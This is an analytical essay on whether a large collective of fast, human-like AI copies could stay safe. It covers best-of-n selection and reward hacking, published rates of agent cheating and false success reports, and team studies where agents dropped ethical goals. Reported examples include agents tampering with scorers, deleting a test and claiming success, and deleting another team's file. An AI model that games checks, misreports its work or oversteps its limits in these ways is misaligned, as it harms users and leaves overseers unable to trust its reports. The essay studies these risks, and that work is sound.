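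Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues in *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* (2018) that researchers should not simply assume that humans are safe. A person's values may work well enough in familiar circumstances and fail in very unfamiliar ones, just as an AI's might. Dai suggests that an emulation could be safer than a human if it lived with other people in a familiar and supportive virtual world. A copy in a research collective would live in nearly the opposite conditions. It would have a million near-identical colleagues, and the human world would seem to barely change. At 100 times human speed, a one-minute wait for a person's reply would feel like an hour and 40 minutes.

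Current language models don't age in Hanson's sense, because their weights stay fixed while they work. An instance changes only through the text it has read and written, and restarting it undoes those changes. A researcher who never learned anything would not be much use for a project lasting decades, but a model that kept learning from its work could change more deeply.

### Short lives and fresh copies

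One remedy is to limit how long each copy runs. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay by an employee of the European AI Office, proposes this as part of an argument that a collective of human-level AIs could be safe. Every copy would shut down after twenty subjective years. At any time, most copies would be less than a year old, and a young copy would watch each older one. The essay first presents these rules for emulations, then recommends them for AIs too.

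A twenty-year limit keeps each copy within a span that people have lived through, so there is at least some evidence about how minds behave over it. At 100 times human speed, those twenty years take 73 days. But the limit does not make the copies' surroundings less strange, and language models can change in much less time. One commenter pointed to experiments in which models talk to each other at length without a task and soon drift into talk of spirals, candles and the void. The essay's author replied that these conversations have no structure, and that fresh copies who read only the last few messages could notice when the others went off topic and warn or replace them.

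Another commenter thought that fresh copies might share a weakness, since a text that persuades one of them can probably persuade them all. Regular replacement would then favor the texts that best persuade new copies. The essay suggests giving each copy slightly different filters and paraphrasing what it reads, which might help. The same commenter also warned that older copies' experiences might change their views of what is right, in a way that new copies could not recognize until they had been through the same things. A new copy that reads only a few messages is hard to corrupt but can't judge years of work, and reading everything may lead it to agree with that work.

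The rules also reduce research labor, by half if the young copies make up half of the collective and only watch. With the parallelization exponents of 0.3 to 0.7 that forecasters assume for large staffs, output would then fall by 19 to 38 percent. A lab that can run millions of copies could accept that loss.

It is harder to replace what each copy learns. A person who needs five years to master a field would spend a quarter of a twenty-year life doing so, and a copy that lives for one year would never finish. A lab could train one copy for five years, save it, and start all the others from that point. The others would inherit its knowledge, but also any change in its values over those five years, and the lab would have no younger copy with the same expertise for comparison. Written notes would pass on some of what a copy learns, but not skills that nobody can put into words.

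Restarting copies more often makes them safer and less useful. A third commenter expected that restarting often enough would prevent trouble, but that anyone who built an AI without constant restarts would win a conflict with those who used them. A lab could therefore know how long its copies stay human-like and still feel pressure to run them longer.

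## When running many copies becomes strong selection

Even if every copy stays perfectly human-like, a lab still has to decide how to use the copies' work. A lab with a million copies could give each one a different task, such as testing a compound or proving a lemma, and use every result. It could also give them all the same task, such as designing a drug, then score the million designs and keep only the highest-scoring one. The copies behave the same way in both cases and cost about the same to run.

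If the lab uses every result, it applies no selection, because each result is an ordinary draw from the base distribution, but if it keeps only the top design, it gets the most extreme of a million draws. AI developers call this method best-of-n, where they score n outputs from a model and keep the one with the highest score. So the argument's third premise, that the collective applies no dangerously strong selection, can hold for one project and fail for the next, even though the same copies work on both.

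### How far best-of-n moves the result

KL divergence, which developers use to keep a trained model near its starting point, also measures how far best-of-n moves a result away from the base distribution. With n candidates, and measured in nats,

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

Dividing by 0.693 converts this to bits. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, credit the bound to earlier work by Beirami and colleagues.

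The formula for the KL divergence comes from ranking all the model's possible outputs by score and giving each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n draws, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is exact if no two outputs tie, and ties can only lower the divergence.

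For 1,024 candidates, ln n is 6.93, which gives 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits. For a million candidates, the result is 12.8 nats, or 18.5 bits. Simply counting one bit per doubling gives 10 bits and about 20 bits. Best-of-n falls a little short of that count because, about 37 percent of the time, none of a million draws lands in the top millionth of the base distribution.

| Candidates | Bits by simple count | KL bound in bits | Chance that a one-in-a-million output appears |
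|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.0002% |
| 32 | 5 | 3.6 | 0.003% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.6 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 14.4 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 95% |

### The one-in-a-million exploit

The last column matters most for safety. Suppose the lab scores drug designs with a program that predicts how well they work and how toxic they are. One design in a million triggers a flaw in the program that gives a poison a perfect score. If the lab asks for a single design, it will almost certainly not trigger the flaw. If the lab asks for a million, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent, and a lab that keeps the top score will then choose the poison.

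The copies' likeness to people does not protect against this, because every design is one that a human-like source would produce. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that best-of-n can return only what the base model could already produce. Whether it finds a rare exploit depends on how likely the base model was to produce that exploit and how many samples the lab takes.

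A flawed score does not always cause this problem. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that adds the same bonus to every output. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so picking the top output does no harm. The drug program is dangerous because its worst error is at the top of the ranking, and selection picks from the top.

### Comparing the total harm

Keeping only the top one of n results causes no more expected total harm than using all n, assuming that harm is never negative and that discarded designs hurt nobody. Let h be the expected harm from using one ordinary result. Using all n results then causes expected harm of n × h. If the lab keeps only one, that result cannot do more harm than all n combined, so its expected harm is at most n × h. This is the quantilizer's limit with n in place of 1/q.

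Using every output therefore never results in less total expected harm than keeping only the best one, and it can result in more. If each of a million separate tasks has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an exploit, the lab should expect one exploit, compared with 0.63 when it keeps the best of a million designs for one drug. Anyone who prefers to use every output needs a reason other than total expected harm.

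One reason is that a million tasks give the lab about 999,999 sound results along with the exploit, whereas one task gives it a single design, which is more likely than not to be the exploit. The harm per useful result is more than a million times higher with one task.

It also matters how bad each harm is and whether anyone can undo it. Researchers find and correct many wrong results without much damage, and a million results with a few bad ones would be a better record than any human field has. But if the rare bad result is the release of a deadly virus, one is enough to cause a disaster, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent in either arrangement. A million copies at 100 times human speed do 100 million researcher-years of work in a year, so a disaster that a human researcher would cause once in 100 million years of work would happen about once a year on average.

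Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so an error in one result may appear in thousands of others. The average number of errors stays the same, but they occur together, and a lab that could correct a few might be unable to correct them all.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, offers rough evidence of how severe the harms from current AI agents are. It collects 3,607 public reports from users whose agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 40.7 percent of the incidents as causing no real damage, 38.1 percent as causing a loss the user could recover from, 17.1 percent as costly to repair, and 3.4 percent as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about a minor annoyance. Even so, a large research program could absorb about four in five of these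 incidents.

The remaining difference is that best-of-n selects for exploits. When a lab uses every result, exploits appear as often as a human-like researcher would produce them, and the lab doesn't favor them over honest work. When the lab keeps only the top-scoring result, an exploit that raises the score has an advantage over every honest attempt, including attempts that an ordinary safety check would have handled well.

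*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simulated robots. At each step, a robot's control model proposed several short sequences of movements, a simulator predicted the outcome of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best score for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator's predictions. They then considered a rule that let the robot choose only among sequences the simulator predicted to be safe. With five candidates, the robot chose an unsafe sequence in 95 decisions. With 75 candidates in the same situations, it did so in 161. No further filter based on the simulator's predictions could catch these choices, because the simulator had rated all of them safe.

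### The rise and fall of true quality

Researchers had often seen strong selection backfire before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the first detailed curves of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often score a language model's answers with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Checking these scores against real people's judgments at every level of selection would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, used those to pick the best of n answers, and then scored the chosen answers with the large model.

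As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the change in the true score fits a simple formula:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, α measures the benefit of light selection, and β measures how quickly the small model's errors undo it. They chose the formula using up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

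The gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and disappears when d is twice that, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaks at 3 nats, for example, a lab reaches the peak with about 55 candidates and loses the whole gain at 12 nats, with about 440,000. The answer selected from a million candidates would be slightly worse than a single answer drawn at random.

Larger reward models, and reward models trained on more comparisons, held up better under selection. The size of the model that wrote the answers made little difference. Gao and colleagues tried two sizes, one five times as large as the other, and the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This weakens the case for the proposal, because it suggests that keeping each copy ordinary does not make it safe to select among their outputs. However, the evidence is limited to two versions of GPT-3, and neither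 could have worked out how a score was calculated and set out to exploit it, as today's agents sometimes do.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the fall in quality to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value, and the highest-scoring answer is often one that the scorer overrated. Under the paper's assumptions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A lab that can measure true quality on a sample could therefore look for the peak and stop there.

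Khalaf and colleagues also tested softer selection, which picks candidates at random but favors those with higher scores. In one test, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 percent of its answers. Once there were about 50 candidates, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10 percent more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring answer. Aminian and colleagues likewise found that softening helps most when the proxy is poor. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n by how often its answer would beat another in a direct comparison. They find that best-of-n can still be exploited by that standard, and propose a variant that provably cannot.

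The size of the fall varies widely. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question on three reasoning tests and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They also tried measuring how typical each answer was. They trained a network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual.

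| Test | Highest accuracy, reward model only | Reward model only, 512 answers | Reward model and typicality, 512 answers | Typicality only, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, nine bits of selection turned a weak performance into almost total failure. On the two harder tests, taking the most typical of 512 answers and ignoring the reward model's scores worked best. That supports the proposal's basic idea that ordinary behavior is worth preserving, though a research breakthrough is by definition not typical.

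### How often present agents cheat

The exploit in the drug example was rare, but agents now in use cheat much more often than once in a million attempts. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) says in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

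The table shows what some of these rates would mean if they held for every task a lab gave its copies.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs in a million | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41,000 | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 | over 99% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186,000 | over 99% |
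| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509,000 | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 | over 99% |

The rates almost certainly do not hold for every task. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to test for cheating, and ordinary work presumably offers fewer temptations. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1 percent rate as Fable, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so a million runs might contain 12,000 to 78,000 instances of cheating.

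Still, the last column shows that a little selection can turn a good record into a bad one. A lab that uses every result from GPT-6.2 Astra gets honest work more than 99 percent of the time. If it instead runs the model 100 times on one task and keeps the result with the best score, the chance that at least one candidate is a cheat is better than even, and a successful cheat may well outscore all the honest attempts.

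The rate in real use is in the same range. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it failed to convert. At that rate, a million sessions would contain about 20,000 false claims of success. A manager who continued only the projects with the best reports would favor projects with false claims over ones whose agents had honestly reported failure.

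Asking the agents whether they cheated does not reliably catch this. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits and questioned them afterward. The models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 9.1 to 14.1 percent for four of these models, over 475 runs each.

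### Selection that nobody announces

A lab that intends to use every result can still select among them, because it constantly decides which results to publish, fund, copy and learn from. Each decision discards something, and the people making it rarely measure how much.

Publication is the best-known case. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) warns that automated research systems can try many methods on the same test data and report only the one that did best. If 100 methods would each get 70 percent of questions right in the long run, and a lab tries them all on the same 500 questions, the best will score about 75 percent by luck. With a million methods, the best will score about 80 percent. Readers who see only the best score will mistake luck for improvement. They could correct for this if the lab also published how many methods it had tried.

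Because people have limited time to read, this selection gets stronger as the number of copies grows. If a million copies each write a weekly report and the lab's staff can read 100 a week, choosing which 100 applies about 13 bits of selection. Any automatic ranking of the reports becomes a proxy under heavy selection pressure, even if everyone thinks of it as a reading list. The staff could also read a random sample, which would at least show them what the copies usually do.

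A manager who funds the ten most promising of 1,000 proposals also applies about 6.6 bits of selection, and favors proposals with overly optimistic forecasts. If the lab then publishes only the most impressive tenth of the results, that adds another 3.3 bits. If both stages select for the same trait, such as confident claims, the published work comes from the top thousandth of the original proposals by that standard, even though neither decision looked extreme on its own.

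Copying spreads whatever seems to have worked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), more than 20,000 agents worked on problems while sharing a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told the agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated.

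Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A lab that wants its copies to share results therefore has to remove cheats from the shared record, not just mark them as bad.

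Developers often keep the runs that passed a check and train the next model on them, which makes the selection permanent. Some of those runs may have passed by cheating. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models passed a set of cybersecurity tasks 41.5 percent of the time on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. In the other passes, they cheated by, for example, looking up published solutions or reading the file that held the answer. Cheats made up about 15 percent of all runs, but they would make up about 37 percent of the training examples for a model trained only on the passes.

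Instructions reduced the cheating but didn't end it. The harshest prompt Kouremetis tried, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, lowered the rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still got some passes by cheating. Warnings made four models cheat more. Faisal also describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If a lab trains on a cheat that one copy found, every later copy may use it too.

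### The Goodhart Singularity

All these forms of selection are most dangerous when the score can't be checked against results outside the lab. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems improving themselves inside a datacenter would have this problem. They would keep improving on the company's own tests and seem to approach superintelligence, but the gains would not carry over to the outside world.

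Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they can practice. For most kinds of work, the available text describes the work instead of recording it. Reed compares training an AI politician on books about politics to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently from data does not help if the right data do not exist. Simulation does not help enough either, because some of the missing facts, such as what customers will buy, do not exist until people act. Reed also cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming test.

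Reed considers this good news, since it would mean that superintelligence has to wait for slow and visible use of AI across the economy. It is less reassuring for a lab that relies on many copies, which doesn't need them to become superhuman but does need their results to be right. A million copies judged by internal tests could appear to make decades of progress while mostly just getting better scores on those tests. In alignment research, the lab might then trust a safety method that works only on its safety tests.

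However, a research lab can run experiments and check proofs instead of relying on scores that a model has learned. Reed concedes that coding is an exception to the argument, because an AI company can use its own code and see whether it works. Mathematics is also an exception, as machine-checked proofs of long theorems show. In experimental science, results come from the physical world, so a confident tone doesn't affect them as it can affect a learned score.

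Khattar and colleagues' robots did better when a more accurate simulator checked the candidates. With an accurate simulator, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of attempts completed safely from 43.8 to 49.8 percent and cut safety violations from 10.3 to 4.5 percent. With flawed simulators, the same increase raised safe completions only to 47.0 percent and cut violations only to 9.1 percent. In one group of tasks, which Khattar and colleagues picked because the effect was strong, going from 30 to 75 candidates with a flawed simulator cut safe completions from 82 to 70 percent. In another task, moving a frying pan, the robot almost never succeeded with a flawed simulator and always did with an accurate one. The control model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the check.

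Repeating an experiment removes many of its errors. If a lab tests a million worthless ideas and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work, about 50,000 will appear to. Testing those again leaves 2,500, a third round leaves 125, and a fourth leaves about six. But a reward model with a blind spot gives the same wrong answer every time, so rerunning it doesn't remove the error. Repeating an experiment also doesn't fix a contaminated sample or a badly designed measurement, which other people have to find by using a different method.

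The main difficulty is that good checks are slow and expensive. A lab with a million ideas and the budget for 100 experiments has to choose which ideas to test, and a learned score is the obvious tool. Choosing the top 100 applies about 13 bits of selection to the score, and those 100 ideas may all be exploits. If the experiments then reject them, the lab has wasted its budget but harmed nobody. The experiments prevent harm only if the lab waits for the results before using an idea, and only if they measure harm as well as benefit. For example, a trial that records only tumor size would pass a drug that shrinks tumors but destroys the liver.

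## Whether the group steers strongly though no member does

Even a lab that doesn't select on any score can end up with a collective that changes the world enormously. Steering means reliably bringing about outcomes that would otherwise be very improbable, and a group can do this even if no member could alone. Scientists have done it together for centuries. A collective that did as much in a few years might be dangerous even if every copy behaved like a decent person.

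### Steering without strong selection

Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes measuring steering by ranking the possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, then calculating how likely an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been if nobody had aimed for it. A one-in-a-million chance counts as about 20 bits.

These bits depend only on how improbable the result was, whereas bits of selection depend on how many candidates somebody generated for each one they kept. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's measure ignores the number of attempts. That makes it a poor measure of efficiency, but it is suitable for measuring how strongly a group can steer outcomes.

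Suppose a project requires 100 decisions in a row, each with ten plausible options, of which only one works. A group that guessed all 100 in advance would succeed once in 10^100 attempts, so success amounts to 332 bits of steering. A group that tests the options for one decision before moving on to the next, as most research does, needs at most 1,000 tests. It never chooses among more than ten options at a time, so each choice requires only about 3.3 bits of selection.

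If the group runs experiments that show which option really works, it ends up with something that works. But if it judges every decision by the same flawed score, 100 weak choices can add up to very strong selection for the flaw.

The amount of steering also depends on what the outcome is compared with. An airliner is extremely improbable as a random arrangement of metal, but was close to inevitable once the world had thousands of aircraft engineers. Similarly, a collective might do only what a human civilization would be expected to do in a thousand years and still steer strongly, because it produces a world that nobody would have expected without it.

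Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky's measure differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more than a number of bits in some domain. But the difference may not matter much to people who live alongside a powerful group.

### What human groups can and can't do

No doctor could have eradicated smallpox alone, but a worldwide campaign did it by 1980. Smaller groups also outperformed individuals in most of the seven studies described in AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, which covered tasks such as solving puzzles and learning mazes. In one study, from 1932, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had usually caught the mistake.

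Large organizations still have weaknesses. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could, but a company the size of Microsoft would have played Go in 2010 only slightly better than its best player. Big strategic decisions seem more like Go, and companies often make worse ones than their smartest employee would. Hiring more people doesn't make anyone think faster. Employees also want different things, and an executive may turn down a profitable crime for fear of prison.

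Fast copies would have fewer of these limits. They could think faster than any employee, and Arbital expects that an AI could add perfectly cooperative copies of itself as computing power became available. *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for groups much more powerful than any that exist today. A large enough collective of fast copies might qualify.

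It is less clear how much a group of identical minds gains from its size. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes copies of a single agent as the extreme case of a group with coordinated goals, but calls it an open question how much such a group improves on its members. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first emerge from a patchwork of weaker agents with complementary skills. Identical copies would all have the same skills.

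### Centuries of change in a few years

In 1974, two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. If a collective running at 100 times human speed invented something similarly harmful and people took the same 13 years to respond, the collective would have 1,300 subjective years to invent other things. Laboratory work would slow it down, but people would still fall behind.

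If the copies did the monitoring and negotiating themselves, 13 subjective years of this work would take 47 days. They might respond to harm faster than people ever have. But people would be relying on the collective to want to limit itself and to agree on how, rather than on their own institutions.

### The AI Collective argument

David Matolcsi's essay *The IABIED statement is not literally true* is the most direct argument that such a collective could be safe. Its title refers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of steering and prediction. They argue that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Matolcsi offers a counterexample in eight steps:

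1. Billions of emulations of a smart, cooperative person, running at 100 times human speed, would soon surpass humanity in science, economic output and military power.
2. If the person were also decent, the emulations would probably not kill everyone.
3. Methods similar to current ones can probably produce an AI about as smart, cooperative and decent as that person, at least over several years under normal conditions.
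4. Billions of copies of this AI at 100 times human speed would also surpass humanity.
5. By the book's own definition, they would be a superintelligence.
6. They would probably not kill everyone, for the same reasons as the emulations.
7. Running more copies faster still counts as using methods similar to current ones.
8. Someone could therefore build a superintelligence with such methods without making everyone's death overwhelmingly likely.

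The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 6. Step 3 is close to the premise that each copy can stay human-like. Matolcsi supports it by noting that one copy at human speed couldn't take over the world, so developers could safely test it for months and retrain it when it misbehaved. Step 6 assumes that the copy's good behavior continues when one copy becomes billions. Matolcsi supports this by pointing to the limits on copies' lifetimes and hopes that enough copies would notice when others went wrong.

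Matolcsi only has to show that the chance of disaster is below the 90 percent or more that the book implies. The plan depends on three claims: that the copies would be powerful enough, that each could be decent, and that the group would stay decent. If each is 47 percent likely given the ones before it, the plan has slightly more than a 10 percent chance of working, which is enough for Matolcsi's conclusion. A 99 percent chance of success would require each claim to be about 99.7 percent likely. Matolcsi agrees that relying on the plan would be "deeply irresponsible".

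### Replies to the argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the first reply. He reads the book as making three separate claims, any one of which would be enough for disaster. The first is that nobody has a plan that works, even on paper, for aligning a superintelligence. The second is that if somebody did have one, it would fail on the first real attempt, as new rockets do. The third is that developers would race one another instead of being careful.

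Byrnes thinks the AI Collective fails on the second claim because a civilization differs from one person in many ways that nobody has tested. The Collective might, for example, build a different, much more powerful AI that is badly misaligned, "just as actual humans seem likely to do right now". He thinks it fails on the third claim because competitors won't stop at human level. Byrnes offered this partly as a guess at what Yudkowsky and Soares would say, but agreed with both points.

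On competitors, Matolcsi concedes that billions of ordinary copies are probably not the most efficient way to get a superintelligence, and that the more efficient ways probably lead to more unified and more dangerous minds. Matolcsi claims only that a careful group without competitors would have a better than 10 percent chance.

Another commenter was more hopeful about what the collective would build. A more capable, misaligned AI would threaten the copies as well as people, so the copies would have their own reasons to postpone building one, and they might coordinate better than people have. This is plausible for copies with one owner. If several companies each ran a collective, the collectives could end up racing each other as the companies do.

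One commenter doubted that running a huge, fast collective counts as the "normal conditions" of step 3. A copy's decency might depend on regular contact with people, and each copy in such a collective might talk to a person a thousand times less often. Another commenter thought that the group's abilities would survive the move to a collective better than its values. A false belief about the world eventually leads to failed predictions, which give the copies a reason to correct it, but a change in values produces no such signal.

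One commenter expected the collective to split into warring factions, with humans as collateral damage. People with incompatible goals, such as the two sides of a territorial dispute, might each try to win over part of the collective. Copies that favored making more copies of themselves would also become more common. If a variant made 10 percent more copies of itself in each generation, it would grow from one in a million to half the collective in about 145 generations. If each generation lasted one subjective year and the copies ran a hundred times faster than humans, that would take less than a year and a half. A lab could prevent this growth by setting the number of copies itself and starting each from the same original, as long as it kept control over both.

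### Good people operating a machine none of them understands

In his 2018 critique of Christiano's plan, Yudkowsky had raised a more basic problem with step 6, which is that a group of safe members is not automatically safe. If good people each operate one part of a machine that runs a program, and none of them knows what the program does overall, their goodness has no effect on what it does. Each person could follow a harmless rule, such as replacing one symbol with another, while the machine designs a weapon.

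Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use it to order the food they like. Letting the machine's operators break the rules when they wished would not help either, because an agent's good intentions can guide only what it understands, and the operators would not know which symbol would improve the outcome.

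The proposal is less exposed to this problem than Christiano's plan, since its copies would be able researchers who understand their own work. Yudkowsky thought that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things, and he was even willing to give some people "the keys to the universe", expecting them to hand the keys back later. But he added that such a civilization could still go wrong collectively. A million researchers might each understand one project while nobody understood what all the projects together made possible.

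Christiano replied that misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures in the system that create trouble", and doesn't appear just because a system has many parts. The plan was to start with agents that contain no such pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. Christiano also agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a process that optimizes for something bad. Yudkowsky's example was a large group that becomes smarter than its members, tries to maximize their approval, and so learns to manipulate them.

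On Christiano's view, adding a thousand copies that read and summarize papers should be harmless in itself, but ranking the summaries by how much other copies approve of them creates a pressure to please. This agrees with the evidence on selection among outputs. Even without harmful pressure, though, there is no guarantee that anyone in the group will prevent harm.

### Teams that drop what each member would have done

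Experiments with current models suggest how that can happen. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In one task, the agents had to advise a regional bank on raising its profits, and discriminatory lending was an easy way to do so. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents met the business goals better than a single agent did but behaved less ethically. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the single agents' proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and the teams' proposals 0.38.

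Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, seldom raised ethical concerns. Some agents with broader roles did, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped including them in later emails. A single agent working alone saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics.

The gap varied between models. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks but stayed at 0.14 on a task about recommending news. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap in most tests of two GPT models. One scored low on ethics even when working alone, and the other struggled to work in a team.

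*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 costs $1,445 per patient. So each team had to choose between saving lives and saving money. In a second task, the teams built a news recommender and had to choose between readership and accuracy.

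| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | Share of recommended news that was accurate, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
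| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

A 59-point drop means missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a developer could not have predicted either gap from how the model behaved when acting alone.

The main cause is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, the effect that makes a bystander less likely to help when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it when they found that it missed sick patients. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

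Asking the agents to review one another's work, even specifically for safety problems, did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document on the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent for every model.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and both studies used tasks chosen for their conflicting goals, so the results don't show how often teams behave badly in ordinary work. They are still a problem for the proposal, because diffusion of responsibility is a typically human fault, and a copy that was more like a person might be more prone to it.

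Much larger groups also may not behave like teams of nine. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interacting agents develop shared biases that change in strength and form as the group grows. A lab could not assume that a million copies would behave like a well-tested team.

### Humans as chimpanzees might see them

In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) uses the history of our species to argue that AI researchers should think about groups. No single human was intelligent enough to take over the world from chimpanzees, but millions of humans did it by learning from one another over many generations, which made the group far more intelligent than any member.

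This comparison shows that some kinds of harm have little to do with strong selection. People cleared forests where chimpanzees lived because they wanted timber and farmland. They did not need to search through millions of plans or exploit a badly written score, and most of them wished chimpanzees no harm. Copies of a decent person would care about people much more than most people have cared about chimpanzees, and this difference favors the proposal.

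Ngo also compares a collective with a single AI that can do the same amount of intellectual work. The members of a collective must send each other messages, which people might be able to read, while the parts of a single AI may exchange information in a form nobody can interpret. However, a commenter pointed out that efficient messages look like noise to anyone who doesn't know the code. A collective can also reorganize itself more easily than a single mind, but developers may find a collective harder to retrain because they can't easily tell which members deserve credit for a result.

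A collective might pursue goals less single-mindedly if its members' goals differed. But competition between members could make the whole group more dangerous, much as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. Ngo concludes that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the members, and that for a given kind of training it is unclear whether a collective or a single AI is safer.

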